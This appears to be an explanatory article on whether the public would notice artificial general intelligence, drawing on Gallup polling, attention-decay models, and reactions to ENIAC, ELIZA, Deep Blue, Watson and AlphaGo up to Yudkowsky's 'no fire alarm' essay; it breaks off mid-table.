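# Would the public notice artificial general intelligence? Predictions and evidence, 1950 to 2026

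## What it would mean for the public to notice AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which handles only one. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued for more than seventy years about whether anyone could build it and what would follow. Most of that debate is about the machines, but a separate question is whether people who neither work in technology nor study the mind for a living would take much notice if AGI arrived. This question became practical on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its Astra model. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser reported OpenAI's position that AGI may have arrived or become imminent.

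There are three broad possibilities. AGI could pass unnoticed: a company announces it, specialists dispute the announcement, and most people don't know that anything has happened. It could cause a short burst of interest, as the death of a famous singer does, and then drop out of conversation. Or it could become a lasting public concern, like the economy. The first difficulty in telling which of these has happened is deciding when AGI arrived.

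### When AGI would have arrived

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the systems must act with little supervision and do most paid work better than people. A machine that solved every open problem in mathematics but could not run a warehouse would presumably fall short.

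Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) grades a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The laboratory's later paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents the levels as a first step towards measuring progress. The scale, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), runs from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (better than 100% of humans). Of the levels in between, Emerging is roughly on a par with an unskilled adult, while Competent, Expert and Virtuoso require a system to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults respectively. Deep Blue, the chess computer, counts as Virtuoso but narrow. The chatbots of 2023 were classed as "Emerging AGI", so anyone who accepts that level as AGI can date its arrival to that year or earlier. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) uses a different, three-level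 scale and puts the systems of its day on the lowest level, "Embryonic AGI". Its top level requires an AI that can improve itself with no human help.

A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit, so the evidence of its arrival would be in a company's accounts. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, long-standing critics of the term, cite the agreement in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of whoever offers them, and this example supports their argument.

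So whether today's models count as AGI depends on whom one asks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", and had already announced its arrival in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Joscha Bach, who helped to found the field, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and would learn from far less text than today's models do. Even OpenAI seems to emphasize the term less than it used to. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles, published in April 2026, that give AGI less weight than the company's charter did.

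People cannot notice the day AGI arrives if nobody can locate the threshold. They can notice someone claiming that AGI exists, or the effects of the systems themselves, such as a lost job, a new proof or a scam. A person might be indifferent to the claim but care a great deal about the job, so evidence about one reaction is weak evidence about the other.

### Attention, concern, salience and behaviour

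"Noticing" has at least four meanings, and people who argue about whether the public cares about AI often hold evidence for different ones.

Attention is what people look up, read, watch or talk about. Researchers measure it with searches, page views, audience figures and counts of news stories. The most popular source, Google Trends, is easy to misread because it shows relative interest rather than the number of searches. Google takes a term's share of all searches in a given place and period, then rescales the series so that the highest point equals 100. A score of 100 for "AGI" therefore means only that interest in the term was at its peak for that place and period. It could represent fewer searches than a score of 2 for a football club on a separate chart. If searches for a term double on a day when all searches double, the line stays flat. Wikipedia's page views are actual counts, but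 they don't distinguish worried parents from students researching essays.

Concern is the worry that people report when a survey asks them about a subject. The question itself produces some of that worry, because it reminds people of the danger and hints that worry is a sensible answer. Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) gives an example. When Gallup asked Americans in August 2010 to name the country's most important problem, 1% said terrorism. When it read out a list of issues and asked how much each mattered to their vote, 75% rated terrorism extremely or very important. Neither figure is wrong, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of how much terrorism preoccupied Americans.

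Salience is how high people rank an issue against others, especially when nobody has named it to them. It is the stricter test, but it can miss things that people feel strongly about. In July 2020, during a deep slump in the American economy, Gallup found that only 9% named any economic problem as the country's biggest, while 71% called economic conditions "only fair" or "poor" when asked directly. Gallup suggested, only as a theory, that people saw the slump as a symptom of the pandemic and expected the economy to recover by itself.

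Behaviour is what people do, such as how they vote, what they buy, and whether they retrain or keep their children off a product. This evidence, which sounds like the hardest of the four, can mislead because habit is strong and most people have bills to pay. In autumn 2001 roughly three in four Americans named some aspect of terrorism as the top problem, yet Gallup found almost nine in ten going about their business as usual. Their routines did not show how strongly the September 11 attacks had affected them.

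### How Gallup's question works

Of these measures, salience comes closest to the ordinary sense of "a public concern", and Gallup has the longest record of it. Gallup has asked Americans since 1939, and every month since 2001, to name "the most important problem facing this country today". It offers no list of answers. Frank Newport, a senior scientist at Gallup, writes in *Race Relations as the Nation's Most Important Problem* that people reply off the top of their heads. Staff then sort the replies into categories. A typical poll reaches about 1,000 adults by telephone and has a margin of error of three or four percentage points, so a move from 1% to 2% may not reflect a real change.

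Respondents can give several answers, so the totals exceed 100%. In Gallup's figures for 2001, they add up to 132% in July and 108% in October, when one subject dominated. The results also depend on how answers are sorted into categories. In that October poll, 46% named terrorism, or 64% if national security and war are included. Similarly, a coder could file the answer "AI taking our jobs" under technology or unemployment.

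The political scientist John Mueller (1996) called Gallup's question "something of a contest" between the calamities in the news. Wlezien (2003) expressed a similar complaint as a formula in *On the Salience of Political Issues*. He separates an issue's importance to a person, I, from the degree to which it is a problem, P, which grows with the gap between what the person wants and what the person is getting. The person then answers the question by naming the issue with the largest product, I × P.

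As an invented example, suppose a voter gives AI an importance of 0.3 and a problem score of 0.2, for a product of 0.06, and gives the economy an importance of 0.2 and a problem score of 0.5, for a product of 0.10. The voter names the economy, although AI matters more to them. If prices then settle and the economy's problem score drops to 0.2, its product falls to 0.04, and the same voter names AI without having changed their mind about it. Wlezien's scheme also implies that a public thrilled by AGI might never mention it to Gallup, even if people talked about it constantly, because people rarely see something as a problem when it is better than they wanted.

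The words "this country" and "today" also affect the result. In September 2009 Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, randomly assigned 906 members of a national survey panel to four versions of the question. With the traditional wording, 1% named global warming or the environment first. Asking about "the world" raised that to 7%, and adding "in the future" raised it to 14%. When the question asked which future problem would be the most serious for the world "if nothing is done to stop it", the figure reached 25%, the highest of any issue, while the economy and unemployment fell from 49% to 10%. Two further experiments, one by telephone and one online, gave similar results. Many fears about AGI concern the whole world some years from now, and Gallup's wording excludes such fears. A low score for AI in this poll would therefore be good evidence that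 people don't see AI as a pressing problem today, but poor evidence that they are relaxed about where it is heading.

### What counts as lasting

No subject stays at its peak, so a demand that AGI do so would settle the matter in advance. The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of why. According to Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, American interest in most domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

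1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be once people take an interest.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after a dramatic event. People suddenly see the problem and are confident that society can fix it fairly soon.
3. People then realise the cost of significant progress. A solution would take a great deal of money, and part of the problem turns out to come from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Downs's example is the car, which causes smog and traffic jams and which people want to keep driving.
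4. Intense interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, others get bored. By now another issue has usually reached the second stage and has novelty on its side.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in a sort of limbo, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that governments set up during the excitement mostly survive, and the issue gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

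Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population; they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few; and they are not intrinsically exciting, or no longer are. Later political scientists have objected that five stages are too many and that he neglected how one issue can sustain interest in another. His conditions are still useful for identifying when the cycle should not occur. If AGI put a large part of the workforce out of a job, most people would feel it directly, and on Downs's logic they would have no reason to lose interest. If it hurt a few occupations while everyone else enjoyed a cheap and clever assistant, it would fit his conditions well.

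The fifth stage also suggests a more reasonable meaning for "lasting". Interest may fall far below its peak but settle above where it began, and it can revive at the next event. Newport similarly describes race relations in the United States as a "latent concern" that spikes when prompted by the news and then recedes. It reached 52% in Gallup's question in 1963 but hardly registered for most of the last three decades of the twentieth century.

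### How fast attention fades

The same shape, a steep drop and then a long tail, turns up in quantitative work on collective memory. Cristian Candia and colleagues proposed a model in 2019 with two stores of attention. The first is communicative memory, which lives on conversation and fades quickly. The second is cultural memory, which lives on records such as books, articles and films, and fades slowly. Write u for the first and v for the second. Talk dies out at a rate p and turns into records at a rate r, while records lose their audience at a rate q:

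du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

At the start all the attention, N, is talk, and there are no records yet. Solving the two equations and adding u to v gives total attention at time t:

S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)]

For example, with p = 0.75, r = 0.10 and q = 0.05 per year, and a starting level N of 1, the formula becomes S(t) = 0.875e^(−0.85t) + 0.125e^(−0.05t). The half-life of attention, the time it takes to fall to half its peak, is then 0.98 years. At that point the first term is about 0.38 and the second about 0.12, so S(t) is about 0.50.

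The next halving, to a quarter of the peak, takes another 1.2 years, and the one after that takes 2.1 years. Going from an eighth to a sixteenth takes nearly ten years. By then talk has almost stopped and only the slow term is left, with a half-life of about 14 years. A half-life measured in the first weeks is therefore of little use for predicting the tail, which distinguishes a burst from a lasting concern.

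The evidence for the model comes only from citations of papers and patents and online attention to songs, films and athletes. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) states that the model works on a scale of years and would not apply from one day to the next. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021), which tracks mentions of 2,362 people after their deaths, may be a better guide for news. The burst of mentions after a death follows a power law, at^(−b), on top of a constant baseline. The burst drops below the baseline after 14 days in the news (b = 1.34) and 18 days on Twitter (b = 1.54).

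The half-life can be calculated from those figures. If the burst in the news equals the baseline on day 14, then on day 1 it was 14^1.34, or about 34, times the baseline. Total mentions, including the baseline, started at 35 times the baseline and fell to half of that in less than a day. So a claim of AGI that lost half its coverage by the next evening would be following the usual pattern for news, and the drop would not show that the public was indifferent.

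### Two yardsticks

The salience of an issue changes more slowly than media coverage of it. Two recent shocks show how much salience can rise when nearly everyone in a country notices something. Just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named terrorism in answer to Gallup's question; a month later, 46% did. The share naming the coronavirus rose from 13% in March 2020 to 45% in April. According to Gallup, only the economy has scored clearly higher since 2001, at 58% in November 2008.

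| Time since the peak | Terrorism (peak October 2001) | Coronavirus (peak April 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| At the peak | 46% | 45% |
| 1 month | 37% | |
| 2 months | 24% | 20% |
| 3 months | 23% | 30% |
| 4 months | | 35% |
| 11 months | 19% | 25% |
| 12 months | | 20% |
| 14 months | | 8% |
| 5 years | 11% | |
| 9 years | 1% | |

The share of respondents naming terrorism halved in three months, then fell much more slowly. At the pace of the first two months, it would have kept halving about every two months. From January to September 2002 it fell only from 23% to 19%, a pace at which halving would take more than two years. This again fits the two-speed pattern, though the actual decline was less smooth than any formula. The share giving any of the wider group of answers that includes national security and war had not halved by January. Gallup (2002) put that share near half of all respondents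 again in June, then at 30% in July.

The coronavirus shows why a single half-life can mislead. The share of Americans naming it as the nation's top problem more than halved in under two months, and it would have looked like a short burst of concern if counting had stopped there. The virus was still around, but attention had shifted after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd. Gallup (2020) recorded a jump in mentions of race relations from 4% to 19% in the same month that mentions of the virus fell by half. By August the virus was back at 35% (UPI, 2020), and it was still at 20% a year after the peak (Gallup, 2021). It dropped away only after that, as vaccines spread. Gallup's *Sharply Fewer in U.S. Cite COVID-19 as Nation's Top Problem* (2021) gives 8% for June.

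About a year after their peaks, both shocks stood at around 20%, a bit under half of their starting levels. That seems a fair but demanding upper benchmark for AGI, since both killed thousands of Americans within weeks. A lower bar would be a share that stays clearly above its old level for a year or more and jumps again after new events. Terrorism met that lower bar for a long time. It returned to 16% and the top of the list after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino in late 2015, according to The Washington Times (2015). GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) puts it below 1% in August 2026.

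AI starts from a much lower level than either shock reached. Gallup already had a category for "Advancement of computers/technology" in the summer of 2001, but fewer than one in 200 Americans gave an answer that fit it.

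## Thinking machines in the public eye, 1950 to 2016

The first well-known forecast of how people would respond to thinking machines appeared in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. Turing, a British mathematician who had worked on some of the first computers, considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss. He replaced it with a game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. He also made two predictions for the end of the century.

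Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the computer from the human after five minutes of questioning. The computer would therefore have to fool at least three interrogators in ten. This is well short of perfect imitation, which would leave interrogators guessing blindly and wrong half the time. He also predicted that by then "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

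The prediction about machines failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, fairly unsubtle questioning exposed the programs in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game. Moor's *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001) drew the same conclusion from the 2000 contest. Occasionally a program fooled enough judges to make news. PC Therapist fooled 50% of them in 1991 and the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33% in 2014, but these were small one-off trials that provide little evidence about an average interrogator. Language models have done much better since.

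Whether the prediction about people came true depends on whether one looks at how they talk or what they believe. *Look who's moving the goal posts now* (Hauser, 2001) argues that it did, because people routinely acknowledged computer thought in practice. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* argues that it didn't, because more and more people who say a computer is "trying" or "wanting" to do something know they are speaking figuratively, and anyone who has lost a hotel booking because "the computer goofed" will use the words "thinking machine" only as a joke. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) concludes that the use of words has changed but general educated opinion has not yet. That seems about right for 2000 as well, when someone who said a laptop was "thinking" while a file loaded would probably have backed down if challenged.

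Turing had called it absurd to settle whether machines think by "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll". As The New Atlantis points out, he then made a forecast about common usage, which such a survey could test. He expected that people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. A claim that nobody contradicts is no longer news, so Turing was predicting that people would get used to thinking machines rather than be shaken by them.

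### Electronic brains

The wider public had read about thinking machines in newspapers four years before Turing's paper. In February 1946 the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer that the US Army had paid for. It added 5,000 numbers in one second, then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, while the shell's flight would have taken 30. The next day's headlines included "Magic Brain Spurs Science and Technology" and "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein".

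The computer scientist C. Dianne Martin studied this coverage in *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993) and again in *ENIAC* (1995), which sorted the nouns, adjectives and verbs in the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles. Journalists repeatedly called the machine a brain or a robot, and described it as intelligent or infallible. But John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told the Baltimore Sun that it spared scientists the drudgery of calculation and did not replace original thought. The physicist Douglas Hartree complained about the phrase "electronic brain" in a letter printed in The Times of London, but British headlines changed little. In a November 1946 newspaper article about a British computer, even Turing rejected the idea that such a machine could completely replace the human brain.

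Broadcasters and publishers liked the theme too. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, traces the pattern of later popular writing to Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains: Or Machines That Think* (1949), which discussed self-driving lawnmowers and machine translation. On election night in 1952, CBS had a UNIVAC computer forecast the presidential result. The network planned to treat the machine as a slightly comic colleague because its news director doubted that viewers were ready for much high technology. With about 5% of the vote known, the program correctly predicted a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower. Forecasters had expected a close race, so the engineers distrusted the prediction and held it back for two hours. Two years later Barber (1954), reporting for the Daily Mail, submitted a sentence in Russian and received an English version seven seconds later from "the world's greatest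 electronic brain".

Some of the jokes were uneasy. Penn State describes a 1950s cartoon in which a boss scolds an employee for thinking, because the office has an electronic brain for that. Calling computers electronic brains helped people make sense of them, but it also suggested that computers would replace people. Manufacturers responded with a publicity campaign that included testimony before Congress.

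The best-known exaggeration came in July 1958, when the US Navy presented the perceptron, conceived by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A perceptron gives each of its inputs a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and outputs yes or no depending on the total. It adjusts the weights after a wrong answer, and so gradually learns from examples. Today's neural networks descend from it. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The reporters had watched a large IBM computer learn, after about fifty attempts, to tell squares marked on the left from squares marked on the right. The press was not solely to blame for the exaggeration, because the newspaper attributed the expectation to the Navy.

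Martin reports that in surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991, a significant number of people still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines". They agreed, for example, that computers "can think like a human being thinks", or that there is no limit to what they can do. She gives no percentages, so the share could have been a tenth of the public or half.

Martin blames the press for these beliefs and argues that inflated hopes later led to disillusionment. By ENIAC's 25th anniversary in 1971, The New York Times wrote that computers had proved less useful than their supporters supposed and far less harmful than their critics feared. Martin's explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. She compares headlines from 1946 with surveys taken at least 17 years later, without knowing what the respondents had read, and films or advertisements could have had the same effect. Her clippings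 also came from the files of a patent lawsuit, so they are not a random sample of press coverage.

The surveys complicate Turing's forecast that educated opinion would come round to the idea of thinking machines by the end of the century, because many ordinary people already agreed in 1963 that computers think. Most of the disagreement came from engineers and other experts. Around the time Turing's paper appeared, Time magazine reported that experts argued vehemently on both sides. CBS's *The Thinking Machine*, a television programme for a general audience, opened by telling viewers that the digital computer might matter more than the atomic bomb and that "even the scientists" argued about whether machines could think. But none of the surveys shows that people cared much about the question, since agreeing with a statement that an interviewer reads out is a weak sign of interest.

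### ELIZA and the philosophers

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation without any knowledge of the world. It looked for a keyword, split the user's sentence into pieces and put some of them into a stock reply. In one of Weizenbaum's examples, the user types "It seems that you hate me". The program finds "you" and "me", keeps the word between them and produces "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it replied with something like "Please go on". The most famous version imitated a psychotherapist, which was a clever choice because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant.

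Users' reactions to the program alarmed Weizenbaum. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after she had exchanged a few lines with it. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could grow into an automatic form of therapy. Weizenbaum wrote that he had not realised that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He spent much of the rest of his career arguing that people should not give certain jobs to computers, even if computers can do them.

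His evidence was a handful of anecdotes, mostly from people around him, and nobody counted how many users reacted this way. ELIZA had not passed the Turing test either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Turing's interrogator knows that one of the two parties is a machine and is trying to identify it, while ELIZA's users were just chatting. The anecdotes do suggest that people can confide in a program without holding any view on whether it thinks. A survey about thinking machines could easily miss this behaviour.

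Philosophers mostly debated Turing's test, and *The Turing Test* (French, 2000) describes how their debate changed with expectations for AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, wrote that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation. While such hopes lasted, most writers assumed that some machine would pass the test and argued about whether this would prove it intelligent. From the early 1970s they began to ask whether any machine could pass at all. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

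The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been saying so since 1965, and he set out the case at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers of the time wanted to write human knowledge down as facts and rules. Dreyfus replied that a person also has to know which facts are relevant. If that takes a rule, he argued, then another rule is needed to determine when to apply it, and so on without end. He thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, skills and a lifetime of practice in coping with the world, most of which they could never put into words. A chess program beat him in 1967, which delighted his opponents, but one game of chess is poor evidence about common sense. Raj Reddy, a computer scientist quoted by The New Atlantis, replied that a book on what humans can't do would be at least as long.

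In 1980 John Searle granted, for the sake of argument, that a program could answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker. He imagined himself locked in a room, following the program by hand. Slips of paper with Chinese characters come in, he looks up the shapes in a rulebook, and he passes other characters out. His answers satisfy the people outside, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything the computer does, Searle concluded, running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The standard reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese, but his critics rejected this too.

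Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up what to type next. He thought it would pass the Turing test but have the intelligence of a toaster. No one could build it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But Block was arguing against the idea that behaviour alone is enough for intelligence, and for that the machine only had to be logically possible.

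If Searle and Block were right, a machine could do everything that would persuade the public and still not think, so people could not tell from its behaviour whether it was intelligent. Academics wrote a great deal about whether machines could think, and French cites a count of over 1,000 papers on the subject by 1963. In his magazine essay *Thinking machines* (1966), the psychologist George Miller jokingly complained that dozens of books and articles on minds and machines were "appearing daily". Few people outside universities read them, although Searle reached a wider audience through his Reith Lectures on BBC radio in 1984.

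### The AI effect

AI researchers complained that once they got a machine to do something, people stopped counting it as intelligence. This is called the AI effect, though it is unclear who first used the term. The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave his version, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Douglas Hofstadter made it famous, with slightly different wording, as Tesler's Theorem in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In the same year, the writer Pamela McCorduck described in *Machines Who Think* the chorus of critics that greeted each success with "that's not thinking".

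The New Atlantis quotes a later complaint by Martha Pollack, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, that as soon as researchers in the field solve a problem, "we come to view it as just another computer system".

Simon thought that the critics were applying a double standard. He called an act intelligent if people would call it intelligent when a human did it. He knew that a friend was intelligent because the friend played pretty good chess, so he saw no reason to withhold the word from a computer that played better. The computer scientist Drew McDermott similarly wrote in The New York Times in 1997 that denying that a chess computer thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

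The New Atlantis replies that Simon's definition would make any tool intelligent if it did a moderately complex job. A pocket calculator does sums that would mark out a child as gifted, but hardly anyone thinks it has a mind. People can also change their view of a task for the innocent reason that they have learned more about it. They once assumed that good chess required general intelligence because every good player they had met was a person. Then engineers showed that a fast search through millions of positions was enough. Hofstadter moved the goalpost for this reason when he said in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

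AI researchers, like the critics, have also tried to change the standard for machine intelligence. Turing's test, which required a machine to fool a determined questioner in conversation, had not changed since 1950, but by the 1990s several researchers wanted to abandon it. Douglas Lenat, who was building a vast database of common-sense facts, called the test "a red herring". Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that abandoning it was almost a requirement for rational research. They had decent reasons, such as that human conversation is already plentiful, but a sceptic could fairly say that they had found the test too hard.

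So the charge is fair only against people who said beforehand that a task needed real intelligence and then dropped the claim without giving a reason. Much of the public never made such a claim. For them, the AI effect is closer to habit. A search engine or speech recogniser impresses them for a few months and then becomes ordinary, and they can lose interest in it without any view about what intelligence is. Counts of the phrase "artificial intelligence" will therefore miss a good deal of AI.

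### Three contests

Games were easier for the public to follow than philosophy because a match had a date, a human champion and a score. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in New York. IBM reported about 74 million hits on its website for the match, from about four million users. The number of users is the better measure of the audience, since every picture on a page counted as another hit. Four million was a large audience when only about 2% of the world's population was online.

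Newsweek had put Kasparov on its cover under the words "The Brain's Last Stand". Much of the coverage treated the match as a defeat for humanity, and then as a quarrel, because Kasparov suspected that humans had helped the machine and demanded to see its logs. IBM, which had gained a great deal of publicity, declined a rematch and retired Deep Blue. By the following spring, journalists had no machine to write about, people were still playing chess, and anyone who had worried about the human brain had no obvious next step.

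Watson, also from IBM, played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on three evenings in February 2011. It had to work out clues full of puns and allusions, a task closer than chess to what Turing had in mind. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful champions. Between roughly ten and fifteen million Americans watched each evening, compared with about nine million in a normal week. The tone was lighter than in 1997. Jennings wrote under his last answer that he welcomed "our new computer overlords", and viewers enjoyed Watson's answer of "Toronto" to a question about US cities.

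After the match, *Jeopardy!* went back to human contestants and its usual audience. A year later, Watson was mainly business news. IBM was selling products under the Watson name to insurers and hospitals, and a 2013 *New York Times* article described a Cleveland Clinic project to help doctors with diagnoses. The medical business disappointed, and IBM sold most of it in 2022.

AlphaGo drew by far the largest audience. In March 2016 the program, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul. Go has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's kind of search, and many experts had expected that a program would need another decade to beat a top player. DeepMind put the worldwide audience at more than 200 million. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor in Beijing, later wrote that more than 280 million people watched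 in China alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither measures how long people watched, but even a quarter of either would be far larger than Watson's audience.

Most of those viewers were in East Asia. In South Korea, Go is a national game with professional leagues and its own television channels, and Lee was a celebrity. The mood was gloomy as he lost the first three games, then jubilant when he won the fourth. Two days after the match ended, the government announced it would spend one trillion won (about $860 million) on AI research over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

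On March 10, 2017, a year and a day after the first game, the Constitutional Court removed Park from office over a corruption scandal, and Koreans had more urgent things to discuss than AlphaGo. The research money and the phrase "AlphaGo shock" outlasted the excitement, which is broadly consistent with Downs's last stage.

In China, the match may have affected officials more than viewers. In July 2017 the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The New York Times reported at the time that two professors who had advised on AI policy compared the match to a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 frightened the United States into a space programme. It is hard to know how much weight to give this comparison, since anyone seeking funding for AI has reason to cite a famous defeat. The authorities were also not keen on another spectacle, and they stopped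 live broadcasts within the country of the games in May 2017 in which AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player.

Western newspapers covered the Seoul match widely, but as technology news, and it set off no comparable national alarm. Few people in Europe or America play Go or could have named Lee Sedol, and the games began at 1 p.m. in Seoul, which is 4 a.m. in London. Whether the match shocked a country seems to have depended largely on whether people there already cared about Go, and probably had little to do with how well they understood AI.

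### Thirty years of The New York Times

Audience figures show how many people watched a contest, but not whether it changed the amount of discussion afterwards. The best evidence on that comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined every New York Times article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in all.

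Fast and Horvitz first picked out the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left a little over 8,000. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was on five-point scales, and ticked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. Fast and Horvitz kept the paragraphs with an average relevance above 3 and counted the articles that contained them. They then divided each year's count by the total number of articles the newspaper published that year, to account for changes in its output.

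The share fell after 1987, when investment in AI collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to rise steeply in late 2009. Over the whole period, fewer than three articles in a thousand mentioned AI, even if each of the roughly 8,000 paragraphs came from a different article. Only abstracts were available for earlier decades, and mentions of AI were even rarer in them. Between 1956 and 1986, 40 abstracts referred to AI, the first in 1977, while 247 mentioned robots. News reports in the 1950s had used other names for thinking machines, such as "electronic brains".

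The effects of single contests are hard to see in this record. The low came two years before Deep Blue's victory, and the rise started more than a year before Watson appeared on television. The data stop within about three months of AlphaGo's match, too soon to show what followed. Fast and Horvitz don't attribute any turn in the curve to a contest. They call the cause of the rise unclear, but note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about AI researchers who had met at Asilomar, California, and discussed whether their work needed limits. Horvitz had helped to lead the researchers' study, so he knew about it first-hand but may also have been inclined to mention it.

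A short burst of coverage would still be partly visible in annual totals. The newspaper published roughly 100,000 articles a year, so 50 extra articles about a match would add 0.05 percentage points to the year's share, which is noticeable when the average is below 0.3%. They could not explain a rise that lasted from 2009 to 2016. Deep Blue's match did change the subjects that came up in articles about AI. Fast and Horvitz looked for the keywords most closely associated with AI articles in each five-year period, and "chess" emerges in the late 1990s, between space weapons in the 1980s and driverless vehicles in the 2010s. There is no sign that the match permanently changed the amount of AI coverage.

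Coverage was more optimistic than the Newsweek cover suggests. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. Some worries grew faster than others. The share of AI articles that raised the possibility of humans losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level, and worry about jobs also increased sharply. The figures for loss of control rest on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a paragraph counted as a mention if one worker out of three marked it as one. When the researchers checked that rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marks were wrong.

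A newspaper's coverage does not necessarily reflect the interests of its readers, let alone those of people who never read it. Fast and Horvitz tried to check this by training a program to recognise fears of losing control of AI and running it on Reddit posts that mentioned AI between 2010 and 2015. The trend in the posts resembled the trend in the newspaper. This is some evidence that the coverage reflected concerns beyond the newspaper, but people who posted about AI had already noticed it and may not represent the general public.

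## The argument that AGI would give no clear alarm, 2017 to 2022

Nineteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that no such achievement would ever convince everyone that AGI was close. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) mainly addressed people who wanted to postpone this research until AGI was closer, but its explanation of why they would never feel ready applies to anyone waiting for a sign that AGI is near.

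Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is poor evidence of a fire. He couldn't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was actually a fire, and he thought smoke coming from under a door was a stronger sign. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out when they hear an alarm. He explains that the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the danger, everyone knows that the others know, and so on. People can then leave without looking foolish. In his account, people who sit through smoke think they are unsure whether there is a fire, but they are really worried about what the others will think.

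### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's main evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Male students at Columbia University filled out questionnaires in a small room as white smoke came in through a vent in the wall. The experimenters watched through one-way glass and ended the session if nobody reported the smoke within six minutes.

| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
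|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students, none of them actors | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

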